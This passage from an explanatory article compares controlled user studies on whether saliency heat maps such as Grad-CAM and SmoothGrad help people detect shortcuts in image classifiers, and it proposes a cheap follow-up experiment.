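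0.41 × 100% + 0.59 × 62.9% ≈ 78%

Suppose the same people rate the model from 1 to 5. The 41% who understand the rule give it a 2 and the other 59% give it a 4, so the median is still 4. The prediction test would show a gain of 15 percentage points, while the median rating would show no effect.

Real people don't divide so neatly, and some who understand a shortcut will still accept the model, as at least one student did in the first wolf test. But the example shows why a median rating can hide a benefit that a prediction test detects. If the maps caused the drop from 4 to 3 in the 2022 study, a large share of the users must have lowered their ratings, so the drop should not be dismissed as small.

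Diagnosis is harder still, because a clinician who distrusts the model's score must then reach the right answer from the other evidence.

### Who is looking

Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Researchers read the maps in the horse and COVID-19 cases, and many of the test participants were not researchers. But crowd workers did well with an easy shortcut, snow, and the inventors of a heat-map method missed a harder one, the padding.

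The researchers also had more time and better tools than the test participants. In the repeated wolf test, participants in the six groups that saw heat maps spent an average of 169 to 221 seconds on the task and earned $1.40. Someone investigating their own classifier can return to an odd map the next day, compare it with another model's map or write a program to average a hundred maps.

Adebayo and colleagues could have provided some evidence on the effect of experience, because about half of their 200 participants had trained a model before. They report how many people had each level of experience but not how ratings differed by level. Colin and colleagues list the lack of a comparison between experts and novices as a limitation of their approach, and note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

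### Why two controlled studies seem to disagree

Colin and colleagues concluded that heat maps can help people detect a bias. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that they are ineffective for unknown shortcuts. Both teams used control groups and participants who had not been told the shortcut, so the disagreement looks serious. It looks much smaller once the conditions are side by side:

| | Colin and colleagues | Adebayo and colleagues |
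|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 2 | 10 |
| Shortcut | The whole background | Tag, stripes or blur, linked to one breed |
| Pictures | Half showed the model making a mistake | Not reported |
| Participants' job | Work out and predict the model's answers | Say whether they would recommend the model |
| Screening | Practice task, quiz and attention checks | None reported |
| Heat maps | Six methods, of which Grad-CAM did best | SmoothGrad only |
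| Without maps | 62.9% right | Median rating of 4 |
| With SmoothGrad | 78.0% right | Median rating of 3 |

People usually remember Grad-CAM's 84% from the wolf test, but Adebayo and colleagues did not show their participants Grad-CAM maps. SmoothGrad, which both teams tested, shifted people's judgments in the right direction in both studies. The teams reached different conclusions partly because they set different standards. Colin and colleagues asked whether people with maps did better than people without them, while Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people rejected the faulty model.

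Participants in the wolf test also had more help, because the model's many mistakes showed that it was not relying on the animal. In the fox version, participants even read beforehand that the AI was not perfect.

The screening may also matter. To pass the practice task, people had to infer a model's rule and predict its answers correctly on the first attempt. The benefit is therefore an estimate for people who have shown that they can use a heat map. The comparison between groups is still fair, because the control groups went through the same practice and quiz. Adebayo and colleagues describe no such training.

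The choice of measure and the size of the shortcut probably explain much of the remaining gap, but this is a judgement based on the studies' designs, and neither team tested it. None of the studies in the table randomly varied how the researchers picked the pictures, randomly assigned some people to predict a model's answers and others to say whether they would recommend it, or reported how experts and novices did with the same maps. Nobody can randomise which cases are published, but a laboratory could log every classifier it inspects.

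Some of these gaps would be cheap to fill. An experiment could use one shortcut and one kind of map and vary three things: whether people see maps, whether the pictures are random or hand-picked, and whether people predict or recommend. With 30 people in each of the eight resulting groups, it would need 240 participants, about as many as the repeated wolf task. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so the experiment would cost roughly $400.

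Groups of that size would reveal only large effects. If individual prediction scores have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, as in the later repeat by Geng and colleagues, the difference between the maps' benefit on hand-picked pictures and on random ones would have a standard error of about 7 points. The difference would have to reach roughly 15 points to stand out from chance.
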